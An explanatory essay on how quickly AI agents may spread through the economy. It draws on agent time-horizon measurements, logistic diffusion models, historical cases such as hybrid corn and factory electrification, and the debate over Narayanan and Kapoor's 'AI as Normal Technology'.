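# How Fast AI Agents Can Spread Through an Economy

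## What an AI agent is, and what it means for a technology to spread

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or other software. A chatbot answers a question but leaves the work to the person who asked. Economists use "adoption" for the decision of one firm, worker or household to use a technology, and "diffusion" for its spread across a population of possible users. Economists, forecasters and AI companies disagree by decades about how fast agents will diffuse and when the effects will appear in national productivity figures.

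### One office task, done two ways

A clerk at a wholesaler might have to reconcile 400 supplier invoices at the end of the month. Each invoice should match a purchase order and a bank payment, and someone has to explain the ones that don't. With a chatbot, the clerk exports the list, pastes it in and asks which lines look wrong. The chatbot returns fourteen suspect lines, perhaps with a spreadsheet formula. The clerk then opens the ledger, searches the mailbox for missing credit notes, writes to the suppliers and enters the corrections.

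With an agent, the clerk gives one instruction, plus access to the accounting software, the bank records and the mailbox. The agent opens the files, matches what it can and finds the same fourteen mismatches. It then searches the mailbox, finds credit notes that settle six of them, drafts queries to the suppliers about the other eight, and queues the corrections for the clerk's approval. A language model produces each action, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next action. This loop runs until the job is done or the agent gets stuck. The clerk now mostly checks the agent's work. An agent's mistakes are also more serious than a chatbot's, because an agent with permission to write to the ledger can enter an error there without anyone having to act on it first.

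In real products, the line between agents and chatbots is blurry. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI first released for programmers in April 2025 and that people now also use for documents and data. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. So some agent work happens inside the chatbot, and much of Codex's use is plain conversation. Any count of "agent users" therefore depends on which of these uses are included.

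### What agents can do in late 2026

The usual measure of an agent's ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, most often 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures horizons on more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A twelve-hour horizon therefore means that an agent has even odds of completing a software task that would take a skilled person twelve hours. It does not mean that the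 agent runs for twelve hours or can do every shorter task.

The growth has been steep. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for that last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few tasks were left that could show its limit. The human completion times are also uncertain, because as of January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

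METR has since added longer tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports rapid gains that are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. This account is second-hand, and the human times behind it are mostly estimates. The twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is safer to use, together with its wide interval.

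The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another.

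Test tasks also make agents look more capable than they would be in an office. The tests are self-contained and easy to check, whereas an office task, as Lee points out, often depends on other tasks and other people, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. For its November update, METR tried some of this less clearly defined work by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

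Figures from inside OpenAI show the same gap on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. Rough interpolation suggests that the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, a small fraction of a working week. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

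Some of this gap comes from the choice of human baseline. METR's human times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. He argues that the gap is larger than this can explain, but his main comparison, which uses a stricter standard of 80% success, is between the companies' data and extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones. Still, firms buy agents to do their own messy work, so the lower figures are more relevant to diffusion.

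### Breadth, depth and productivity

People who ask how fast AI agents are spreading may want to know how many people or firms use them at all (breadth of use), how much of their work those users hand over (depth of use), or when output per hour rises. These changes can happen years apart, and much of the disagreement over AI comes from confusing them.

Johnston and colleagues give a clear picture of how far breadth and depth can diverge. They looked at everyone active on ChatGPT or Codex, and compared the share of people who used Codex with Codex's share of the output tokens. (A token is the small unit of text in which a model reads and writes.)

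| Users of ChatGPT or Codex, June 2026 | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People on personal plans | under 1% in 28 days | 16.5% |
| People on business plans | 17.3% in 28 days | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all, each week | 99.8% |

Neither column alone is a safe guide to how far agents had spread among business users. Agents appear to have barely reached them in the first column, and to have already displaced the chatbot in the second. Tokens are a poor measure of hours of work, because an agent that retries a failed step produces many tokens for one finished job. The table also covers only people who already use OpenAI's products, and it comes from a paper that OpenAI staff wrote with academics, two of them paid contractors of the company. It is still useful for comparing the three groups, because all of them could use the same tools.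 OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, easy access to training and managers who want them to use the tools. Most firms don't have any of these yet.

Token counts are an even poorer measure of productivity. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the legal department probably did not complete 13 times as much work.

Economists mainly measure productivity as labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or as total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain, and economists cautiously attribute it to better technology and organisation. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which hours stay flat and the stock of machines, buildings and software grows by 6%. Labour productivity rises by 3%. If capital earns a third of national income,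 the extra capital accounts for 2 of those 3 percentage points and TFP for the remaining 1. The difference matters for AI because a country that builds many data centres can raise its labour productivity for a while without much change in TFP.

A rough calculation relates breadth and depth of use to output per hour. Suppose firms with 40% of all working hours use agents, hand over tasks that took up 10% of those hours, and save half the time on them. The saving is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2% of all hours, and output per hour rises by about 2%. This assumes that workers use the freed time to produce something else or that firms stop paying for it. If workers are just less busy during the same paid hours, measured output per hour doesn't rise. The saving should also be net of the time spent checking the agents' work and the time firms spend connecting their systems and retraining staff. Economists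 call spending on such systems and training complementary investment. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that measured productivity had grown slowly despite rapid progress in AI because these changes take time.

### The S-curve

The share of possible users who have adopted a new technology usually rises slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. The standard formula for this S-curve is the logistic function:

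share = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here t is the date in years, and K is the ceiling, the share of the population that will ever adopt. The midpoint, t0, is the date when adoption reaches half of K and the curve is steepest. The number b sets the speed of adoption. While the share of adopters is still small, it grows at a continuous rate of about b, so b = 0.4 a year means growth of nearly 50% a year.

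The main climb, from 10% to 90% of K, therefore takes 4.39/b years. The share reaches 10% of K when the exponential term equals 9, which happens ln 9 / b, or 2.197/b, years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% when that term equals 1/9, the same interval after the midpoint. Much of the dispute over agents is about the value of b, since the climb takes 29 years if b is 0.15, 11 years if it is 0.4, and under four and a half years if it is 1.

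Early data give some information about b but almost none about K. Two technologies that both start at 1% of firms with b = 0.4, but have ceilings of 90% and 30%, would reach 3.2% and 3.1% after three years, a difference too small for a survey to detect. After fifteen years they would reach 74% and 28%. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a technology's first years therefore has to get the ceiling from another source.

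One explanation for this shape is that people learn from earlier users. A firm hears about agents from a competitor or supplier that has one, so the number of new adopters depends on how many firms already use agents and how many could still adopt them. The share grows each year by b × share × (1 − share/K), which gives the logistic curve above. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, start from the same equation and name the work of Everett Rogers (1962) and Frank Bass (1969) as the foundation of the field. Bass's model adds a steady outside influence, such as advertising, without which no one would adopt first. Models of this kind borrow from the study of epidemics, and Dahlke and colleagues (2024), whom Roman and Bertolotti cite, applied one to more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

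The other explanation, which doesn't require contagion, is that users differ in how much they stand to gain, and each adopts once the price falls below that gain. A wholesaler with 10,000 invoices a month will pay for an agent long before a bakery with thirty. If most firms have middling gains and only a few have very large or very small ones, a steadily falling price brings in a few firms at first, then most of them, then the remaining few, so adoption follows an S-curve. The curve is exactly logistic when the logarithm of the gains has a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution with spread s and the price falls at a constant rate c. In that case b = c/s, so diffusion is faster when the price falls faster or when firms' gains are more alike. The price here includes everything the user gives up, including time spent on setup and checking, which may not fall as fast as the price of a token.

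Both mechanisms can produce the same curve, so its shape cannot show which one is at work. But the remedy for slow adoption depends on the mechanism. A price cut would help the bakery more than a persuasive demonstration would, but it would do little for a firm that has never seen an agent do the job.

The spread of agents is more complicated if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Such a technology has a separate S-curve for each industry and task, and their sum can take much longer to level off than any one of them. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, the ceiling for one technology also rises as neighbouring technologies develop, which can restart growth after a plateau. For example, an accounting package built for agents would raise the ceiling for the wholesaler's invoices by letting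 agents do work they previously couldn't do at any price.

### What is in dispute

Those who expect the spread to take decades think b for agents will be much as it was for electricity and computers, because organisations need time to reorganise their work, retrain their staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Those who expect it to take a few years reply that agents reach firms over connections and computers they already own, improve several-fold a year and can do part of the installation themselves. Others expect quick uptake but modest economic growth. They argue that some steps in production, called weak links, will stay slow or costly whatever agents do, and will limit total output however cheap the other steps become.

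## How fast earlier technologies spread

The case for slow diffusion rests on how older technologies spread, and much of that evidence goes back to a study of corn. In the 1920s American farmers grew open-pollinated corn, which breeds freely in the field. Hybrid corn, made by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more. Iowa's farmers planted it on 6% of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, when Alabama's farmers had barely begun to plant it.

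### Hybrid corn and profit

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain such differences. He fitted a logistic curve to the yearly share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He chose each ceiling by eye, trying values until the points lay on a straight line on logistic graph paper, and estimated the other parameters by least squares. This gave each area a starting date (the year it reached 10% of its ceiling), a speed b and a ceiling K. The years in the fourth column below are calculated from his b as 4.39/b.

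| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Speed b | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling, share of corn acreage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Alabama's twelve-year delay in adopting hybrid corn was due to a lack of suitable seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the districts with the most corn per acre of farmland, where selling cost least. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between this density and the date of entry, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where research stations had started late. Much of the apparent reluctance in the national figures was therefore farmers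 waiting for seed that worked locally. A firm with unusual software may likewise have to wait for agents that work with it.

Once hybrid corn seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster where it was more profitable. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so a farmer on good land gained more bushels per acre, and a farmer with more acres gained more in total. Griliches estimated that a district with twice the yield adopted hybrids about 48% faster, and one with twice the corn acreage per farm about 36% faster. He did not observe profit directly, but these two stand-ins for it accounted for 69% of the variation in speed between districts.

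Rural sociologists argued instead that education, status and standard of living determine who adopts early. Griliches added an index of living standards to his comparison of states and found no significant effect. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since poor corn land and poor farmers are mostly found in the same places in the United States. The western edge of the Corn Belt was a better test because farmers there were not especially poor, but their yields were low and erratic. They adopted hybrids slowly. Griliches accepted that personal traits could determine which farmer in a district adopted first.

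His figures also show that a statewide average can understate how fast adoption happened locally. Missouri as a whole took 7.7 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, but its three northern districts took less than four. The state's curve was flatter than those of eight of its nine districts because the districts started at different times.

### How firms imitate one another

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied large companies buying expensive equipment, a different situation from that of a corn farmer, who could decide alone and try a few acres. He followed twelve important innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads, including the continuous mining machine and the diesel locomotive. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average for half of the firms to start using an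 innovation, with wide variation.

The last firms took much longer. Mansfield's *Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (1965) reports that it took about 15 years for all the major railroads to start using diesel locomotives, 25 for centralised traffic control and 30 for car retarders, the trackside brakes that slow wagons in a sorting yard.

In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt if many others already have and if the innovation pays well, and less likely if it needs a large investment. He measured profitability as a ratio, p, which divides the payback period that firms normally demanded by the payback period of the innovation. If railroads wanted their money back within four years and the new equipment returned it in two, p was 2. For a railroad innovation that needed only a small outlay, his estimates come to roughly

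years from 10% to 90% of major firms = 1 / (0.121p − 0.134)

The spread takes about 21 years when p is 1.5 and about 9 when p is 2, so a modest improvement in the return can shorten it by about a decade. An innovation that barely meets the usual required return may never spread.

Profitability and the size of the investment explained nearly all the variation within each industry in how fast innovations spread. But Mansfield fitted six coefficients to only twelve innovations, which makes the close fit less impressive. He also found that, with the same profitability and investment, an innovation took about fourteen fewer years to spread among brewers than among railroads. He suggested that conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway labour might be responsible, but he had no measure of any of them.

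### How a technology spreads inside a firm

After a railroad bought its first diesel locomotive, most of its trains still ran on steam. Mansfield measured how long diesels took to go from 10% to 90% of the locomotives at thirty randomly chosen railroads. The average was nine years. Six railroads took only three or four years, and three took fourteen or more.

The delay within firms comes on top of the delay between firms. Suppose that after eight years, half the firms in an industry have reached the point where 10% of their equipment is new, and that each firm takes nine years to go from 10% to 90%. If the firms are of similar size and their curves are symmetrical, it takes about twelve and a half years for half of the industry's equipment to be new. A survey that asks whether firms use the technology would have reached 50% more than four years earlier.

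Large firms tended to begin sooner, but once they had begun, large railroads replaced their steam engines more slowly than small ones did. Mansfield thought that small railroads found it costlier to run two kinds of locomotive side by side, needed less money to convert and perhaps decided faster. If the same holds for agents, a high rate of first use among big companies will overstate how much of their work agents do. For chatbots, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) traced about half of the growth in output tokens from OpenAI's corporate product between June 2025 and March 2026 to firms that had already adopted it.

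Economists disagree about why railroads took so long to replace steam locomotives with diesels. Part of the reason may be that railroads had already paid for working steam engines and waited for them to wear out. But they also went on buying new steam locomotives long after diesels had come into use, which Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993), in *Competitive Diffusion*, took as a sign that firms find it costly to acquire knowledge that others already have. Some of those railroads may not yet have had a good diesel alternative, however, since a list of major railroad innovations that Mansfield took from K. Healy counts diesel switching, passenger and freight engines separately. The distinction matters for agents because a firm that subscribes to one has little old machinery to wear out, but still has to find out which of its tasks the agent can do.

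### Electric motors in factories

Economists who expect agents to diffuse slowly most often cite factory electrification, which David (1990) described in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts had to turn even when only one machine was needed, and friction wasted much of the energy. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine, and they arranged the machines to suit the shafts.

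Early electric motors in factories usually replaced the steam engine and drove the same shafts, or drove a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Owners saved some fuel, but the gain was small because the building, the belts and the order of the work did not change.

The large gains came when engineers put a motor on each machine. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the rest. Because buildings no longer had to hold up shafts, owners could build lighter factories on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work and use the space overhead for cranes. To get all these benefits, a firm had to build a new factory or thoroughly rebuild its old one, so firms whose old mills still ran well had good reason to wait. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design such plants, and electricity had to become cheaper.

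Edison opened his generating station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached half only around 1920. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that growth in electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of this acceleration. His evidence is a correlation across industries, and the industries that bought many motors may also have modernised in other ways.

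Reorganisation accounts for only part of the forty-year delay. Factories also had to wait for cheap electricity and for power lines to reach them. David himself warned against taking the comparison with computers too far.

### Differences between countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied a much wider sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Few countries recorded when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use changed afterwards, using measures such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity generated. The average lag was 45 years, with a range from more than a century for steam and motor ships to under a decade for the internet. Newer inventions had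 shorter lags throughout the period.

Some of the recent speed may be an artifact of the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in the 1980s could not show a lag much longer than twenty years, and countries it had not reached by 2003 could not raise the average lag. This problem is much smaller for nineteenth-century inventions, and their estimated lags also fell.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively it is used afterwards. Poor countries had caught up considerably with rich ones in how soon newer technologies arrived, but had fallen further behind in how much they used them relative to the size of their economies. An agent sold over the internet can arrive in most countries on the day of its release, so countries will differ almost entirely in how intensively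 they use it.

### From first sale to half of users

The table below shows how many years each of nine technologies took to go from an early commercial sale or service to use by half of a stated population. The telephone and electricity figures come from the US Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, and the tractor figure from its Census of Agriculture. The internet figure comes from the Commerce Department's *A Nation Online* (2002), the mobile phone figure from the industry association CTIA, and the smartphone figure from the Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Ownership 2013*. The figure for cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet, comes from surveys of firms by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives about twenty years from the first mass-market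 personal computer to one in most American homes.

| Technology | Population | Start | Half reached | Years | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | US households | 1877 | 1946 | 69 | *Historical Statistics* |
| Electricity | US homes | 1882 | 1925 | 43 | *Historical Statistics* |
| Tractor | US farms | about 1902 | about 1951 | about 49 | Census of Agriculture |
| Hybrid corn | Iowa corn acreage | 1924 | about 1938 | 14 | Griliches |
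| Personal computer | US homes | 1981 | about 2001 | about 20 | Appel and colleagues |
| Mobile phone | US subscriptions per head | 1983 | 2003 | 20 | CTIA |
| Internet | US households | 1989 | 2001 | 12 | *A Nation Online* |
| Cloud computing | EU firms with ten or more staff | 2006 | not by 2023 (45%) | over 17 | Eurostat |
| Smartphone | US adults | 2007 | by 2013 | about 6 | Pew |

The consumer technologies spread faster as the century went on, though not steadily. Hybrid corn spread through Iowa in the 1930s almost as fast as the internet spread through American homes in the 1990s. Cloud computing, the only recent technology here that firms rather than households adopt, spread more slowly than either, even though a firm counts as a user once it buys a single service.

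National averages hide long delays here too. Appel and colleagues at Anthropic report that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it had reached the cities. They also report that AI reached an adoption rate in two years that took the internet about five.

### Weaknesses in the record

Every technology in the table succeeded. Mansfield chose innovations that he already knew to be important, and all thirty of the railroads he studied eventually gave up steam. The table leaves out technologies that failed to spread, such as the supersonic airliner and 3D television. The record can therefore show how long a successful technology takes to spread, but not how likely a new one is to succeed. Using it to forecast the spread of agents assumes that they will end up in general use.

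The start dates are also a matter of choice. The table's 14 years for hybrid corn run from the first sale of hybrid seed in Iowa. Counting from 1918, when the plant breeder Donald Jones found a practical way to produce the seed, gives 20 years, and counting from the first proposal to cross inbred lines, in 1908, gives 30. Counting from when Iowa reached 10% of its ceiling gives about two. The smartphone's six years begin with the iPhone, but counting from 1994, when IBM sold a telephone with a touchscreen and email, gives 19. For agents, starting with ChatGPT in November 2022 rather than Codex in April 2025 adds about two and a half years.

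Measuring the time from 10% to 90% adoption avoids the problem but leaves out the long early period when a technology is on sale and hardly anyone buys it. That period may matter most to a forecaster, but statistics on it are scarce because few people count the users of a product that isn't selling.

The figures in the table differ even more in what they count than in their dates. The smartphone figure counts households with at least one smartphone, which measures breadth, whereas David's factory figure is the share of all mechanical power supplied by electric motors, which measures depth. Electrification would look faster if it were measured by the share of factories with at least one motor. It is therefore misleading to conclude from the smartphone's 6 years and the electric motor's 38 that technologies now spread six times as fast.

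Even when a curve fits the data well, the conditions behind it keep changing. Metcalfe notes that innovations improve as they spread, suppliers add capacity, and the makers of the older product often improve it in response. Griliches's curves fit well partly because the ceiling on adoption in most of the Corn Belt could only be 100%. He treated them as a summary of the data, not as a law of growth.

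### What the fast cases had in common

Hybrid corn and the smartphone both spread fast, partly for the same reasons. Each offered its users a gain they could see for themselves. Griliches compared the farmer to someone running an experiment, who needs fewer trials to detect a large difference than a small one. Farmers also kept their trials small. Almost none planted all their corn acreage with hybrids in the first year, and they expanded once the harvest had convinced them.

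Hybrid seed, the smartphone and the early home internet all worked with existing equipment. The earliest hybrid seed was expensive, and its kernels were the wrong size for ordinary planting machines. Jones's method made the seed cheaper and the kernels the right size, so farmers could keep their planters. The smartphone ran on existing mobile networks, and the early home internet used existing telephone lines and computers. The telephone and electricity had no existing network to use, so they needed new wires to every building.

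Short replacement cycles also sped adoption. Farmers had to buy seed every spring and could reconsider each time, and many people replaced their phones every two or three years. Locomotives and mill buildings lasted for decades. Suppliers could also keep up with demand. The number of producers entering hybrids in one Iowa district's official yield trial rose from five in 1935 to fifty in 1941. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who visited individual farms sold almost 90% of the seed. Southern farmers had to buy it at a store, because their corn plots were too small to pay for a salesman's visit.

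Most of the technologies that spread slowly required people other than the adopter to change too. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield writes that an innovation can be held back by the need for new knowledge, new behaviour and coordination among several organisations. Some local branches of the painters' union refused to use the spray gun. But he also found that firms and countries that started late tended to replace the old method more quickly once they began. The railroads that waited longest to adopt diesel locomotives could first learn from the others how much diesels saved.

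## The case that agents will take decades to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is among the technologies that spread slowly, because organisations and laws will have to change before it can have its full effect. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Many critics of the slow view have since tried to answer it.

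Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But they think the large economic effects will take decades. They offer this as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and leave out military uses. The essay also recommends that people keep control of AI systems, so some of the delay they predict depends on societies choosing it.

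### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and the limits on its speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
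| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals at work | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the product, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

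METR's time horizons belong in the first row. They can double every few months while the other three stages move at their own pace.

The limit on methods matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They do suspect that AI researchers are herding now, much as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades.

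At the product stage, the need to learn through real use limits progress. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, which was possible because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers had to make each round safe before starting a larger one. Agents that book travel or answer customers fall in between. Their mistakes do less harm than a crash, but too much for a firm to let an agent learn by making thousands of them.

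Much of what an agent needs to know is also not written down. The wholesaler's clerk may know that one supplier always sends its credit notes late, though no document mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to learn such things separately in each industry, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks, partly because firms don't want to share sensitive data with AI companies.

### Why costly errors slow adoption most

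For an earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still ran on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that use lags invention by decades in such fields. They think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to anticipate every condition a complex model will meet.

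The main medical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital software, that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis well in past records because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it, but a warning is useful only before the doctor has acted.

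Regulation adds to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to respond to new dangerous uses too, as they did when they introduced automatic trading halts after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that these examples come from a period when a hospital had to buy each tool, install it and teach staff to use it. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at nearly everything. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, often without involving their institutions. It argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan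 and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up to the essay, gives a much lower figure for one serious use, asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors did this in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A majority used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys probably counted different things, since "clinical decision-making" can cover a quick check of a treatment plan. Because the doctor still makes the decision in either case, even the 76% figure is weak evidence that hospitals would soon let an agent order the treatment.

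In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

### How much early users used it

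One survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that, in the same study, this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a 25% gain during the hours in which people used AI, so the total was small mainly because they used it for so few hours.

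The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in its first three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used each. They say AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC by some measures. This is possible, but they give no figures for hours of PC use that would settle it.

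In their guide, they warn against confusing a product's release with its diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They say instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but people still have to change their habits.

After GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think longer, the use of thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI had removed an obstacle to adoption by redesigning its product, so users didn't have to learn anything. People may not have changed how they work just because they were using a feature they didn't choose. But the episode suggests that companies can quickly remove some of the barriers at the early-use stage, which weakens the slow view somewhat.

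### Why better models don't lift the later limits

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that the later limits lie outside the AI system. A better model does not by itself change a firm's approval rules or determine who pays for a mistake. Their guide cites American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the cost of not modernising it is enormous. They also argue that earlier software has sped up many of the tasks AI does well, and that the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation.

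When GPT-5 disappointed many people, some readers moved towards the slow view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake, because the pair's forecast assumes that capabilities will keep advancing rapidly. For the same reason, they said, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of the forecast.

The claim is most convincing for laws and institutions. It is weaker for learning and safety, which limit early use, because these depend partly on how good the model is. A more reliable agent needs less checking, and people need less training to use one that understands vague instructions. Both improvements make agents easier to adopt, even if no organisation or law changes.

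### What they say about coding agents

Programming agents are a harder test of the argument. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) focuses on software because AI is furthest along there, regulation is light and adoption has been "exceptionally rapid". It describes a software engineer's work as a sandwich of three layers: deciding what to build, executing it by designing and writing the code, and delivering it by testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. Agents have compressed the middle layer, but people still do most of the work in the other two.

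Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. They also cite earlier research in which developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If agents made coding instantaneous and nothing else changed, output per hour would rise by about 10% at the low end of that range and by more than 150% at the high end. A 30% gain would mean that coding had taken up about 23% of developers' time. Releases are a rough measure of output, though, since one release can contain far more than another.

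Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the outer layers to get much thinner. They argue that once firms can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any firm a competitive advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They give two reasons why the delivery layer would remain. Today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code that nobody has tested and understood. Even if that changed, societies could still insist on human accountability through norms, liability law and regulation. Better models could overcome the first obstacle, so the claim that capability alone will not remove the delivery layer depends on what societies choose to require.

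The 2026 essay also places the delay later, after adoption. It acknowledges that adoption in software was fast but most of the extra code had not yet turned into extra releases. This is close to the view that uptake will be quick and growth modest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most other professions to be better protected from sudden change because they are more heavily regulated.

### Agents that adapt themselves

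Agents might help redesign the offices that use them, which electric motors could not do for factories. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the original essay, raises the possibility that AI will adapt to existing jobs, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project thinks AI already fits easily into many kinds of work, because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

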